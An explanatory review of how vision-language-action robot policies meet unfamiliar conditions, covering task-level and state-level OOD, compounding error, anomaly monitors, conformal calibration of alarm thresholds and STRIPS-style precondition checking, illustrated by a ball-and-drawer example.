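# Detecting out-of-distribution conditions in robots and routing them to local recovery, a planner or a person

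## What counts as an unfamiliar condition for a robot

A robot arm that follows written or spoken instructions usually runs on a controller that engineers trained from demonstrations. People steer the arm through a task many times, and a neural network learns to reproduce their movements from the camera images. Such a controller works well in scenes that resemble the demonstrations, and much less predictably elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers call a condition out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the data used to train or calibrate the model. For a robot, the term covers events as different as a change in lighting and a drawer that someone shuts just as the arm is about to fill it. The robot can often ignore the change in lighting, but it has to respond to the shut drawer.

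### The parts of an instructed robot

The *policy* is the learned controller that turns camera images, the robot's state and an instruction into movements. Some robots also have a *planner*, which breaks a long request into subtasks and passes them to the policy one at a time. A *monitor* runs alongside the policy and raises an alarm when execution looks abnormal. The *operator* is the person who gives the instruction or supervises the robot, and who can change or cancel the task.

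In much recent work the policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA). Engineers build one by fine-tuning a vision-language model (VLM), a network that reads images and text and answers in text, on robot data so that it outputs actions. In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write the policy as π(A | o). The observation o contains the camera images, the instruction and readings from the robot's joints and gripper. The output A is an *action chunk*, a short sequence of K future actions predicted at once. A planner, if there is one, turns the request into an intermediate target, often a short phrase such as "pick up the ball", and the policy acts on that target. Most VLAs use only the current observation, as Kadam and Parsa note, so their input does not record that a drawer was open two seconds earlier.

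The robot often executes only the first part of a chunk of predicted actions before a new chunk replaces the rest. In an example from *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a policy predicts ten actions and the robot executes five, moving on old information during those five. The paper defines staleness as the average time between a camera image and the execution of an action computed from it. If the robot pauses for each prediction, staleness is (H − 1)/2 + L control steps, where H is the number of actions executed per chunk and L is the prediction delay in steps. With H = 5, 50-millisecond actions and a 100-millisecond delay, staleness is four steps, or 200 milliseconds.

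This can matter a good deal when objects move. In simulated tasks with targets travelling at 0.1 metres per second, Wen and colleagues found that a 100-millisecond delay cut success from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task, but only from 86.5% to 74.0% on another. Some of the loss came from the pauses rather than from stale images. Other systems go longer without a new observation. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) puts the longest gaps at half a second to a second. A drawer can close in that time, and the policy cannot respond until it receives its next image.

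### Why small errors grow

A policy trained by imitation learns from the states its demonstrators visited. Skilled demonstrators seldom fumble, so the data contain few examples of how to recover from a fumble. Suppose the policy makes a small error and the gripper ends up two centimetres to the left of any position in the demonstrations. Its next prediction is based on an unfamiliar image, so it is more likely to be wrong and may move the arm even further away, a problem called *compounding error*.

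Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the classic account in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, which builds on an earlier result by two of them. If mistakes had no effect on later states, a policy that errs with probability ε in the states of the demonstrations would make an expected Tε mistakes over T steps. But a single mistake can lead to states in which every later action is wrong, and there are T chances to make the first one, so the bound on expected mistakes rises to T²ε. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, Tε is one mistake and T²ε is 100, which is every step of the task.

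A policy can do this badly on some problems, but the formula describes the worst case rather than a typical rate. Ross and colleagues also show that the extra cost grows only in proportion to T if the policy's error rate is ε in the states it reaches itself and an expert could undo any single mistake within a few steps. Their training method, DAgger, aims for this low error rate by running the learned policy, asking the expert for the right action in the states it reaches, and retraining on the enlarged dataset.

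The theoretical results are worse for continuous actions, such as robot movements. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that the older bounds assume a learner that usually matches the expert's action exactly, which it cannot do when the action is a list of real numbers. They construct problems in which the error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the physical system damps disturbances by itself and the expert acts smoothly and predictably. Their proof applies only to imitators that are equally smooth and predictable. It does not cover policies that execute actions in chunks or sample them from a diffusion model, and these did better in their simulations. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also keep the error small. Recent VLAs commonly use chunks and generate them by diffusion or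 a related method, so the exponential result is a poor guide to how their errors will grow.

How much compounding error harms a policy depends partly on the amount of data. Zeng and colleagues tested for compounding error in a simulated furniture-assembly task. They reasoned that if errors compound badly, a policy should do better when it commits to several actions at a time, because it has fewer chances to react to its own mistakes. With 100 scripted demonstrations, the policy worked best when it executed four actions per observation, but with 200 or more the effect largely disappeared. The experiment looked at the best execution length on one task and did not measure how often drift ends in failure.

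The same study showed that a policy can fail without reaching an unfamiliar state. Human demonstrators act partly from memory. For instance, they pause, and a policy that receives only two frames cannot tell how long a pause has lasted. Some of the trained policies hovered over a table leg and approached it repeatedly without ever grasping it, though each attempt closely resembled the demonstrations. An alarm for unfamiliar states could easily miss this failure.

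A scene can also be unfamiliar from the first frame, before any drift. Kadam and Parsa review two sets of tests built on LIBERO, a widely used suite of simulated tasks. In the first set, OpenVLA and π0, two VLAs that scored above 90% on the standard version, fell to 0% when the testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions. A newer model, π0.5, still scored 38% on one group of tasks. In the second set, changing the camera viewpoint or starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%, and the instruction had little influence on many of the models. If a policy barely responds to its instruction, correcting that instruction may not change what the arm does.

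### A ball, a drawer and two kinds of trouble

The example that recurs from here on comes from Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RC-NF*, who built a detector for abnormal execution and tried it on a real arm. The arm runs π0 and has the instruction to place a blue ball into an open drawer. Two things can go wrong on the way. The drawer may close, or the ball may end up on the table. (In the experiment a person took the ball from the gripper and put it there.)

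Zhou and colleagues use the two events to distinguish two kinds of unfamiliar condition. The closed drawer is *task-level OOD*, which means the scene no longer matches the instruction, so someone or something must revise, replace or confirm the instruction. The ball on the table is *state-level OOD*, which means the instruction still holds but the robot or the object has drifted from the states in the training data. The ball can still go into the drawer, but none of the successful demonstrations show the arm moving towards the drawer with an empty gripper.

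A more formal version helps with less tidy cases. Treat an instruction as a set of preconditions, facts that must be true for it to make sense or work, together with a goal. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, supplies the second half of this: the instruction specifies a goal state implicitly, and the task is complete when the world matches the instruction's intent. The two conditions then read:

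- Task-level OOD: a precondition of the remaining work is false, or the goal is out of reach, or the user no longer wants it.
- State-level OOD: the preconditions hold and the goal is both reachable and wanted, but d(s, D) > τ, where s is the current state of robot and objects, D is the training data, d is a measure of distance and τ is a threshold.

The phrase "remaining work" is needed because a precondition stops mattering once the steps that depend on it are done. For example, once the ball is in the drawer, it no longer matters whether the drawer is open. Cameras can in principle show whether the preconditions hold, and often whether the goal is reachable, but the scene may give no sign of whether the user still wants the goal.

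Engineers choose the distance d, and their choice affects which conditions count as unfamiliar. A new tablecloth is far from the training data if d compares whole camera images, but it makes no difference if d compares the positions of the gripper and ball.

Whether a condition counts as state-level or task-level also depends on whether it is judged against the user's request or the planner's subtask. Suppose a planner has issued the subtask "lower the ball into the drawer". That subtask requires the ball to be in the gripper, so if the ball falls, the subtask no longer fits the scene, although the user's request still does. The two levels are easy to confuse even with the definitions at hand. Zhou and colleagues treat the displaced ball as state-level in their main text but call the same events task-level in a figure caption.

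### Four cases that call for different responses

The two definitions leave out unfamiliar inputs that do no harm and scenes that are dangerous whether or not they are familiar, and a working robot will meet both.

| Case | Does the instruction still fit? | Is the state close to the training data? | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-level OOD | No | Yes or no | The drawer closes, and may also knock the ball from the gripper | Revise, replace or confirm the instruction |
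| State-level OOD | Yes | No | The ball lies on the table while the empty gripper heads for the drawer | Local recovery, such as backing up and regrasping |
| Harmless novelty | Yes | No | The table has a new cloth, and the policy succeeds anyway | Continue |
| Immediate hazard | Yes or no | Yes or no | A person reaches into the drawer as the arm descends | Stop |

In the first row, both kinds of trouble can occur at once. If the closing drawer knocks the ball loose, the instruction no longer fits the situation and the arm has also left its usual path. The robot has to both regrasp the ball and open the drawer before it can put the ball in.

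State-level OOD and harmless novelty have the same answers in the table's two middle columns. They differ only in whether the policy would succeed without help, which nobody knows for certain until the run is over. The harmless case is common, at least in simulation. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested OpenVLA on ten LIBERO tasks under seven kinds of change, including changes to the lighting, camera, instruction wording and object layout. Of 1,400 runs that began under such a change, 751 succeeded, so a robot that stopped at every change would have interrupted more successes than failures. Failure rates ranged from 27.5% for layout changes to 77.5% for camera changes, but every combination of task and kind of change included both successful and failed runs. The kind of change therefore helps predict how likely failure is, but not whether a particular run will fail.

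The exact proportion may not apply elsewhere, because it comes from one policy and depends on the mix of changes the researchers chose. Each change was also present from the first frame, so the figures do not directly cover changes that happen during a task, such as a ball falling halfway through.

The hazard row is based on risk rather than novelty. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of safety in robotic manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) include among their aims avoiding states in which continued autonomous execution is unsafe or no longer justifiable. Demonstrations may well contain hands near the drawer, in which case the distance d would stay small while a person was at risk, so a stop needs its own trigger. Task-level trouble can also become a hazard if the policy carries on. Kim and colleagues list violated preconditions, as well as excessive force and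 jamming during execution, among the ways a task becomes unsafe. An arm that keeps pushing a ball against a closed drawer could produce all three.

### When the wording fails and the aim survives

Zhou and colleagues define task-level OOD as a condition that requires replanning, but the closed drawer shows that this settles the remedy too quickly. Taken literally, the instruction can't be carried out, because there is no open drawer. But a user who asked for the ball to go into the open drawer probably wanted the ball put away, and "open" may only have described how the drawer looked at the time. By the standard in the review quoted above, which is whether the world matches the intent, the task is still achievable. The replan in the robot trial followed this reading: reset the ball, open the drawer, then carry out the original task. A planner could work that out without asking a person.

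Now suppose the user shut the drawer on purpose to keep the ball out. The camera image and the label would be the same, but reopening the drawer would be a mistake, and the robot should ask. A similar doubt arises when a person takes the ball out of the gripper. When this happened in the experiment, the researchers could class it as state-level because they knew they still wanted the ball in the drawer, but in a kitchen the person may simply want the ball. If the ball rolls off the table and out of the arm's reach, the goal becomes unreachable and the event counts as task-level, but a person has to pick the ball up because no new sequence of subtasks will bring it back.

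## Detecting that execution has departed from normal

A planner or a person can't decide whether to reopen a drawer or pick a ball up again until something detects that the run has gone wrong. The policy can't be relied on to do this. In the robot trial, Zhou and colleagues found that π0 on its own kept moving towards the drawer after the ball had left the gripper, and also carried on after the drawer had closed. A separate monitor has to detect such failures within a fraction of a second, because the arm keeps moving in the meantime.

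Most fast monitors turn each moment of a run into a single number, an *anomaly score*, and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Many learn only from successful runs, because nobody can list every possible failure in advance and staging failures on a real arm is expensive and sometimes dangerous. The monitors differ mainly in the signal they use to compute the score. Some use the visible motion of the arm and the objects, some use the policy's internal features or its planned actions, and some train a small extra model to read the internal features.

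### Scoring the motion of the arm and the objects

RC-NF, the detector from the blue-ball trial, scores how improbable the objects' recent motion is, given the arm's movements and the task. It uses images from one external camera. On the real arm, the VLM Gemini 2.5 Pro identifies the objects named in the instruction (the ball and the drawer) and draws a box around each in the first frame. SAM2, a segmentation network, then traces their outlines through the video. RC-NF lays a grid over each outline, and the image coordinates of the grid points over twelve successive frames form the input x. A second input, the condition c, contains the positions of the joints, gripper and hand over the same frames and a vector that identifies the task.

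The model is a *normalizing flow*, a chain of reversible functions that maps complicated data onto a simple bell-shaped distribution. During training, points from successful demonstrations pass through the chain, and the network adjusts until the results, z, cluster around a centre μ that belongs to the task. Because every function in the chain is reversible, the density of the original points follows exactly:

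log p(x | c) = −½‖z − μ‖² + Σ log |det Jᵢ| + constant

The first term measures how far the points land from the task's centre. In the second term, Jᵢ is the matrix of derivatives of the i-th function, and its determinant corrects for how much that function stretches or squeezes the space. The anomaly score is −log p(x | c). If the stretching stays the same, a window that lands one unit from the centre scores 0.5 above the minimum, and one four units away scores 8 above.

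The chain has twelve functions. Each leaves one half of the window unchanged and rescales and shifts the other half, by amounts that a neural network computes from the unchanged half, the state of the arm and the task. The network so learns which object motions go with which arm motions in a successful run. In the demonstrations, the closed gripper carries the ball towards the drawer. If the gripper advances while the ball lies still on the table, the combination has a low density and the score rises.

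Researchers usually rate such scores by *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some papers write AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Three failed runs and four successful ones make twelve pairs, and if the failed run scores higher in eleven of them, the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank normal cases above abnormal ones. AUC is convenient for comparing monitors because it needs no threshold, but a monitor with a high AUC can still raise far too many alarms once a threshold is set.

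Zhou and colleagues built a simulated benchmark, LIBERO-Anomaly-10, with three kinds of fault. The gripper stays open when it should close on an object, or the object slips because the simulator sets the gripper's friction to zero, or the arm carries a book towards the wrong compartment of a desk caddy. They label every moment before the fault normal and every moment after it abnormal. Their comparison includes three VLMs, which rated the video for abnormality from 0 to 10, and FAIL-Detect, a 2025 detector that feeds image features and robot state together into one density model. The AUC values were:

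| Monitor | Gripper stays open | Object slips | Wrong compartment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC-NF | 0.931 | 0.920 | 0.968 | 0.931 |
| GPT-5 | 0.914 | 0.894 | 0.490 | 0.850 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.875 | 0.855 | 0.529 | 0.821 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| FAIL-Detect | 0.788 | 0.667 | 0.656 | 0.718 |

GPT-5 came close to RC-NF on the two gripper faults. The gap in the averages comes largely from the wrong-compartment fault, where all three VLMs did about as well as guessing. That fault was tested on only one task, the book and the caddy, with three wrong destinations. The VLMs, all 2025 models, were also at a disadvantage because they received one 256 by 256 pixel frame per second, whereas the simulator gave RC-NF the exact position of each object in the first frame. The result shows that a small specialised detector could beat 2025 VLMs at judging where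 an arm was heading, but it is weak evidence about newer models given sharper and more frequent images.

Zhou and colleagues also tested RC-NF with parts removed. Without the arm's state, AUC on the open-gripper fault fell from 0.931 to 0.633. This makes sense because a gripper that fails to close doesn't disturb the object, so the fault shows only in how the arm and object move relative to each other. In a further test, the training data included successful runs to the front, left and right compartments as separate tasks, so a movement to the left was familiar but still wrong for an instruction that named the back. RC-NF's performance hardly changed, but it dropped to about 0.6 without the task vector, and FAIL-Detect's dropped to 0.5. A monitor that measures only whether a motion is familiar will miss an arm that performs the wrong familiar task. RC-NF avoids this for the ten tasks in its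 training set because each has its own vector, but an instruction outside the set has none.

Processing one frame on a consumer graphics card (an Nvidia RTX 3090) takes 86.7 milliseconds: 50 for SAM2, 1.7 for the grid points, 30 for the flow and 5 for everything else. That is less than two of the 50-millisecond control steps in the earlier example of a policy's delay. Detecting a fault also requires the score to rise past the threshold, which takes more or less time depending on how quickly the motion starts to look odd.

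### Distance in the policy's features, and plans that disagree

A monitor can work without a separate vision system by using the policy's own computations. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals from these computations and raises an alarm when either crosses its threshold.

The first reading measures how far the policy's current features are from those it produced on the training data. The features are the numbers in the network's last layer before it outputs actions, with one set for each action in the chunk. After training, Seligmann and colleagues pass the whole dataset through the policy once and record the mean m and covariance matrix Σ of the features f at each position in the chunk. During a run, they compute the squared *Mahalanobis distance*, (f − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − m), which measures a deviation relative to the usual spread in that direction. For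 example, a deviation of 5 contributes 25 for a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but 0.25 for a feature with a standard deviation of 10. The score is the largest distance at any position in the chunk.

Recent VLAs make this slightly awkward, because they generate actions by starting from random noise and refining it, so the features differ from one call to the next even when the image is identical. Seligmann and colleagues get round this by feeding in the same noise every time. Separate statistics for each position also helped. On a real drawer task with the policy π0.5, pooling the statistics across positions cut detection quality from 0.69 to 0.43. (The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, *recall* is the share of failures that trigger one, and a perfect detector scores 1.)

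The other reading rises when the policy keeps changing its plan. If a policy predicts ten actions and executes five, its next chunk covers the same moments as the five it never executed, so the two plans should agree. The score is the average difference between the planned hand positions, divided by the range of movement in the new plan. A two-centimetre disagreement therefore counts for 0.5 in a four-centimetre movement and 0.1 in a twenty-centimetre one. Since a policy can change its plan once and still succeed, Seligmann and colleagues smooth the score over time so that only persistent disagreement raises it much. The method cannot work when the robot executes each chunk to the end, because the chunks then don't overlap.

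They tested plan disagreement and feature distance on six real tasks with two policies, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA. Plan disagreement was the better signal when the arm became jerky. On a precise block task with π0.5, it scored 0.95, against 0.73 for feature distance. Feature distance tended to do better when a policy kept repeating a failed movement or fell back on a default motion unrelated to the scene. On the drawer task with π0.5, it scored 0.69, against 0.62 for plan disagreement. Combining the two usually gave a score between theirs or slightly above both, and added one to three milliseconds to each prediction.

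The blue-ball example suggests why one reading is not enough. An arm that moves smoothly towards the drawer with an empty gripper may produce chunks that agree perfectly, and then only the features can reveal the failure. Seligmann and colleagues describe failures that both readings can miss, such as a policy that confidently stops or one that ignores its instruction. In either case, the features can stay close to the training data while the plans stay consistent.

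FIPER, another 2025 detector, also pairs a novelty score with a score for the actions. Its novelty score uses a network with fixed random weights and a second network that learns to imitate the first on successful data. The imitation is poor on unfamiliar inputs, so the size of the error serves as the score. FIPER scores the actions by sampling many chunks from the same observation and measuring their *entropy*, roughly how widely they scatter. Seligmann and colleagues drew 32 samples at each prediction for this measure and found it too slow to run live on their VLAs, so they computed it afterwards from recordings. With π0.5, it scored higher than VLA-FAIL's combined alarm on a kitchen task (0.95 against 0.74) and a task with a food mixer (0.93 against 0.79), but lower on the blocks (0.60 against 0.81). Replacing the Mahalanobis distance with FIPER's imitation error, on the same features,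 made almost no difference on average. Across all these tests, the best monitor varied with the task and the policy.

### Probes that read the policy's internal state

Unfamiliar features don't always lead to failure, as with the new tablecloth, so several groups have instead trained a *probe*, a small model that predicts something about the run from the policy's internal activations.

SAFE, also from 2025, trains its probe on successful and failed runs and labels every step with the run's outcome. If the ball slips at step 150 of a 200-step run, SAFE treats the 149 steps of competent work before the slip as examples of failure. One version of SAFE reduces this problem by giving later steps more weight, but the weights follow a fixed schedule regardless of when the failure happened.

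Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, use the same outcome labels and leave the training process to locate the failure. Their probe gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and two penalties shape the scores. One compares the highest score in a failed run with the highest in a successful run:

penalty = max(0, m − highest failed score + highest successful score)

With a margin m of 0.5 and peaks of 0.7 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.2, and it disappears once the peaks are at least 0.5 apart. The formula doesn't specify where in the failed run the peak should be. The other penalty uses the step where a failed run's score jumps most as the start of the failure, and it applies unless the average score after that step exceeds the average before it by a margin. The second penalty alone produced a poor detector, because the jump means little until the first penalty has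 given the scores some structure.

Park and colleagues report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left unflagged. Random guessing again scores 0.5. On LIBERO tasks that were not in the probe's training data, Hide-and-Seek reached 0.834 with OpenVLA and 0.892 with π0, against 0.775 and 0.801 for the better version of SAFE. On a real arm handling cubes, SAFE scored slightly higher than Hide-and-Seek on the training tasks (0.992 to 0.966) but much lower on new ones (0.797 to 0.914). On VLABench, another simulated suite, Hide-and-Seek fell from 0.856 on the training tasks to 0.713 on new ones.

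Both methods need failed runs, which are hard to collect. *Progress Probes P^2* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses successful runs instead, training a linear probe to predict from π0.5's activations how much of the task remains. At step t of a successful run of length T, the remaining share is 1 − t/T. During a new run, the score is the predicted share minus the expected share, 1 − t/μ, where μ is here the average length of a successful run. Suppose that average is 20 seconds, and at 10 seconds someone takes the ball from the gripper and puts it back on the table. If the probe's estimate jumps back to 0.9, the score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A run that gets ahead of schedule has a negative score and never triggers an alarm.

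Bhardwaj and colleagues tested several monitors on the same 600 simulated runs, half of them failures. They then repeated the comparison with three of the six tasks held out of the monitors' training data, averaging over all twenty ways to choose the three. The policy had trained on all six tasks. For the AUC values below, each whole run is scored by the highest score the monitor gave during it.

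| Monitor | Signal | Trained on failed runs? | All tasks | Tasks new to the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simpler version | Policy's activations | Yes | 0.930 | 0.896 |
| Progress Probe | Policy's activations | No | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| FAIL-Detect, applied to activations | Policy's activations | No | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| FIPER, novelty score | Camera images | No | 0.874 | 0.661 |
| FIPER, entropy of actions | Sampled actions | No | 0.793 | 0.843 |

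FAIL-Detect does far better here than it did on LIBERO-Anomaly-10, so the features it received and the kinds of fault may explain much of its weak showing there. Monitors that measure unfamiliarity lost most of their value on new tasks (last column), where successful runs are unfamiliar too. Park and colleagues found the same pattern with OpenVLA, where a Mahalanobis-distance detector fell from a balanced accuracy of 0.670 to 0.513. Monitors trained to recognise failure or progress held up much better. This is a serious weakness in monitors that measure unfamiliarity, because a monitor for out-of-distribution conditions will often operate in conditions its designers never recorded.

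The Progress Probe's results also need some caution because elapsed time is part of its score. A failed run continues until the time limit, so the score tends to rise late in a failed run whatever the activations contain, and elapsed time may account for some of the AUC. The timing of the alarms is consistent with this. With the threshold set for false alarms on 5% of successful runs, the probe had detected none of the failures a quarter of the way through the episode, 19% by halfway, 54% by three quarters and 64% by the end. When Bhardwaj and colleagues compared individual moments instead of whole runs, AUC on all tasks was 0.788.

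On a real arm, the probe averaged 0.78 on the same moment-by-moment measure, the best of the monitors Bhardwaj and colleagues tried. Results for individual tasks were erratic. When the task was to pour coffee beans without spilling any, AUC was 0.26 if the probe's training data included that task and 0.84 if they didn't. The test had only 20 runs per task. A few spilled beans also take up very little of the image, and the researchers suspect that the activations may barely change in such cases.

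### From a score to an alarm

Engineers can set the alarm threshold by *conformal calibration*. Suppose an engineer records 40 successful runs not used in training and wants no more than 15% of future successful runs to trigger an alarm. The engineer takes the highest score from each run, sorts the 40 values from lowest to highest, and uses the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where n is the number of runs, α is the allowed false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 41 × 0.85 = 34.85, so the threshold is the 35th lowest of the 40 values.

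The formula follows from counting the places where a new run's maximum can fall among the 40 sorted values. There are 41: below the smallest, between two neighbours, or above the largest. If the new run is successful and comes from the same conditions as the 40, each place is equally likely. Six of them lie above the 35th value, so the probability of a false alarm is 6/41, or 14.6%. This holds however the scores are distributed. It also holds for a monitor that is useless at detecting failures, because the calculation uses only successful runs. Tests with failures are needed to measure how many the monitor catches.

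The 14.6% figure is also an average over all the sets of 40 runs that the engineer might have recorded. The true rate differs from set to set, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points, so a robot calibrated this way could easily raise false alarms on 10% or 20% of its successful runs.

Using each run's maximum, rather than every separate step, is essential. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, a successful run of 300 steps would have three false alarms on average. If errors at different steps were independent, only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of successful runs would have none. Real steps are not independent, because neighbouring images are nearly identical and false alarms come in bursts. Fewer runs would therefore have a false alarm than this calculation implies, but the problem remains serious.

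Warnings that are active for only a small share of steps can still interrupt a robot several times per run. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a probe on OpenVLA's activations to recognise the last steps before a failure, using runs in which a black rectangle covered part of the image. Within failed runs of this kind, the probe distinguished those steps from others with an AUC of 0.972. They set the warning threshold at the 95th percentile of per-step scores from runs with unaltered images. In those runs, warnings were active during only 2.63% of steps, but there were 3.32 separate warnings per episode on average, so a robot that stopped at each one would stop about three times per run.

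Some of those warnings may have been correct, because OpenVLA failed in 43 of the study's 100 episodes with unaltered images. But Mahato and Ren counted the warnings on the same runs they had used to set the threshold, and new runs could easily have produced more.

The accumulation of errors also affects comparisons with VLMs. Park and colleagues tested an open VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, by having it classify frame by frame whether a run was failing. Its balanced accuracy was 0.712, against 0.843 for Hide-and-Seek, and it took 2.3 seconds per step, against a thousandth of a second. But a single frame classified as a failure was enough to count the whole run as failed, so a VLM that made occasional mistakes would misclassify many good runs. Requiring several failure classifications in a row might have narrowed the gap.

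A monitor's false alarm share also depends on how often failures occur, which AUC does not reflect. Suppose a robot with a Progress Probe fails in 100 of 1,000 runs. At the threshold described above, the probe would catch 64 of the failures and interrupt 45 of the 900 successful runs, so about two in five alarms would be false. If only 10 runs in 1,000 failed, it would raise about six correct alarms and 50 false ones. As a policy improves, a larger share of an unchanged monitor's alarms will be false, and whoever answers them will have less reason to take each one seriously.

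### When new runs differ from the calibration runs

The conformal argument depends on the new run coming from the same conditions as the calibration runs. The exact requirement is *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the new and calibration runs would not change their joint probability. An out-of-distribution condition breaks this requirement almost by definition.

Suppose the 40 calibration runs took place on a bare table and someone then lays down a patterned cloth. The policy may still work well, but if the monitor's score depends on the whole image, every run on the cloth might exceed the old threshold, raising the false-alarm rate from 15% to 100%. The OpenVLA tests by Zhu, Liu and Liu showed that harmless changes are common, and a threshold calibrated on unchanged scenes doesn't guarantee the false-alarm rate under any of them. A score that ignores the background would avoid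 the false alarms caused by the cloth.

A change in conditions can also make a monitor miss failures. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image from side to side instead of covering part of it, the AUC of the same probe fell from 0.972 to 0.689. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how such a probe would perform in new conditions. Even the higher figure is inflated, because the training and test runs shared their tasks, starting positions and random seed. Changing the image's colours caused no failures in 100 episodes, so this novelty was harmless and the probe had no failures to detect.

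Small calibration sets can lead to too many false alarms even when conditions stay the same. Seligmann and colleagues set each of their two alarm thresholds using 20 successful runs, chosen at random from the same batch they used for testing, and aimed for a false-alarm rate of at most 5% per alarm. With π0.5 on the drawer task, the combined alarm went off in 33% of successful runs. Combining two alarms accounts for a rate of up to 10%, but five of the twelve combinations of task and policy exceeded that.

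Chance probably contributes to this. With 20 runs and a 5% budget, the formula sets the threshold at the highest of the 20 scores. There is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that all 20 scores fall below a level that one successful run in ten exceeds, which makes the threshold too low. One odd calibration run can also push the threshold so high that real failures score below it. On the block task with π0.5, the feature distance caught 3% of the failures at its calibrated threshold, but its precision-recall area was 0.73, so a different threshold would have caught many more.

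Some methods vary the threshold over time. Park and colleagues compute a separate threshold for each moment of a run from the scores that successful runs usually have at that point, which allows for naturally awkward phases such as the grasp. This works if runs follow a similar schedule. Seligmann and colleagues kept a constant threshold because their drawer runs varied too much in length. A robot that backs up to regrasp a ball also falls behind the usual schedule, and a threshold meant for the moment of release could be quite wrong while the arm is still reaching for the ball a second time.

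A threshold from 40 recorded runs is still much better than a guess, and Mahato and Ren rightly describe their percentile as a calibration rule and not a safety guarantee. For the error rate to hold in a kitchen, an engineer would have to calibrate in kitchens, with the lighting, clutter and tablecloths the robot will encounter, and recalibrate when those change.

### The same alarm for a closed drawer and a fallen ball

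A robot can't choose the right recovery from an anomaly score alone, even a perfectly calibrated one. In the trial by Zhou and colleagues, RC-NF's score rose above the same threshold when the drawer closed and when the ball went onto the table. The robot needed a new plan after the first event but only another attempt at the old plan after the second. The score measures how improbable the motion is under the training data, so a ball that rolls a long way across the table may well score higher than a drawer that slides shut by a few centimetres.

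Combining several scores gives a little more information. If the policy's plans keep changing while its features stay close to the training data, it is probably failing to settle on a plan in a scene much like those it trained on. It may be carrying on smoothly in a scene unlike any in that data if the features are far from the training data but the plans agree. Both patterns describe the policy's behaviour, and a closed drawer could produce either. A Progress Probe might report the same delay for an arm that has lost the ball and for one pushing against the front of the drawer. To tell these cases apart, a system has to compare the scene with the instruction and check whether the drawer is open, where the ball is, and whether the ball can still go into the drawer.

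## Checking whether the instruction still fits the scene

To compare a scene with an instruction, a robot needs a list of the facts that the rest of its task depends on. Engineers at the Stanford Research Institute worked out how to derive such a list around 1970 for Shakey, a wheeled robot that moved between rooms and pushed boxes. A program named STRIPS planned Shakey's tasks as sequences of actions, and a second program, PLANEX1, carried out the plans. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes how PLANEX1 ran only the part of a plan that the task still needed, and reran parts of it when necessary.

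### Working backwards from the goal

STRIPS represents an action by its preconditions, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (1972), stored the finished plan in a format called a *triangle table*. The table records which action produces each fact and which later actions rely on it, so the executor can look up what must be true at any point for the rest of the plan to work. An engineer can find the same facts by starting at the goal and moving back one action at a time:

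facts needed before an action = (facts needed after it − facts it makes true) + its preconditions

The action must also leave intact every other fact needed after it.

Suppose the plan is to open the drawer, grasp the ball, place the ball and close the drawer. The goal is to have the ball in the drawer and the drawer closed. Closing the drawer makes "drawer closed" true, so that fact comes off the list, and the preconditions for closing it (an open drawer and an empty gripper) go on. Placing the ball puts it in the drawer and empties the gripper, so those two facts come off, and "ball in gripper" goes on. Grasping the ball removes "ball in gripper" and adds a ball within reach on the table and an empty gripper. Opening the drawer removes "drawer open" and adds "drawer closed". The result is a list for each point in the plan:

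| Next action | Facts that must hold now | A change that matters | A change that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | Drawer closed, ball within reach on the table, gripper empty | The ball rolls off the table | The ball rolls a little way across the table |
| Grasp ball | Drawer open, ball within reach on the table, gripper empty | The drawer closes | A cup appears at the far end of the table |
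| Place ball | Drawer open, ball in gripper | The drawer closes, or the ball falls | Someone puts a plate where the ball used to lie |
| Close drawer | Ball in drawer, drawer open, gripper empty | Someone takes the ball out | A second ball appears on the table |
| None (finished) | Ball in drawer, drawer closed | Someone takes the ball out again | Anything that happens on the table |

The executor reads the table from the bottom up and takes the first row whose facts all hold. If the ball drops onto the tabletop while the drawer is open, that row is "grasp ball", and the robot picks the ball up again without a new plan. If a person drops the ball into the drawer, the row is "close drawer", and the robot skips two steps.

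If the drawer closes while the gripper holds the ball, no row fits, because placing the ball needs an open drawer and opening the drawer needs an empty gripper. A planner has to add a step that puts the ball down first, and the replan in the trial by Zhou and colleagues did begin by resetting the ball. If the closing drawer knocks the ball onto the table, more has gone wrong, but the first row fits and the robot restarts the existing plan. Whether a closed drawer calls for a new plan therefore depends partly on which steps the old plan contains.

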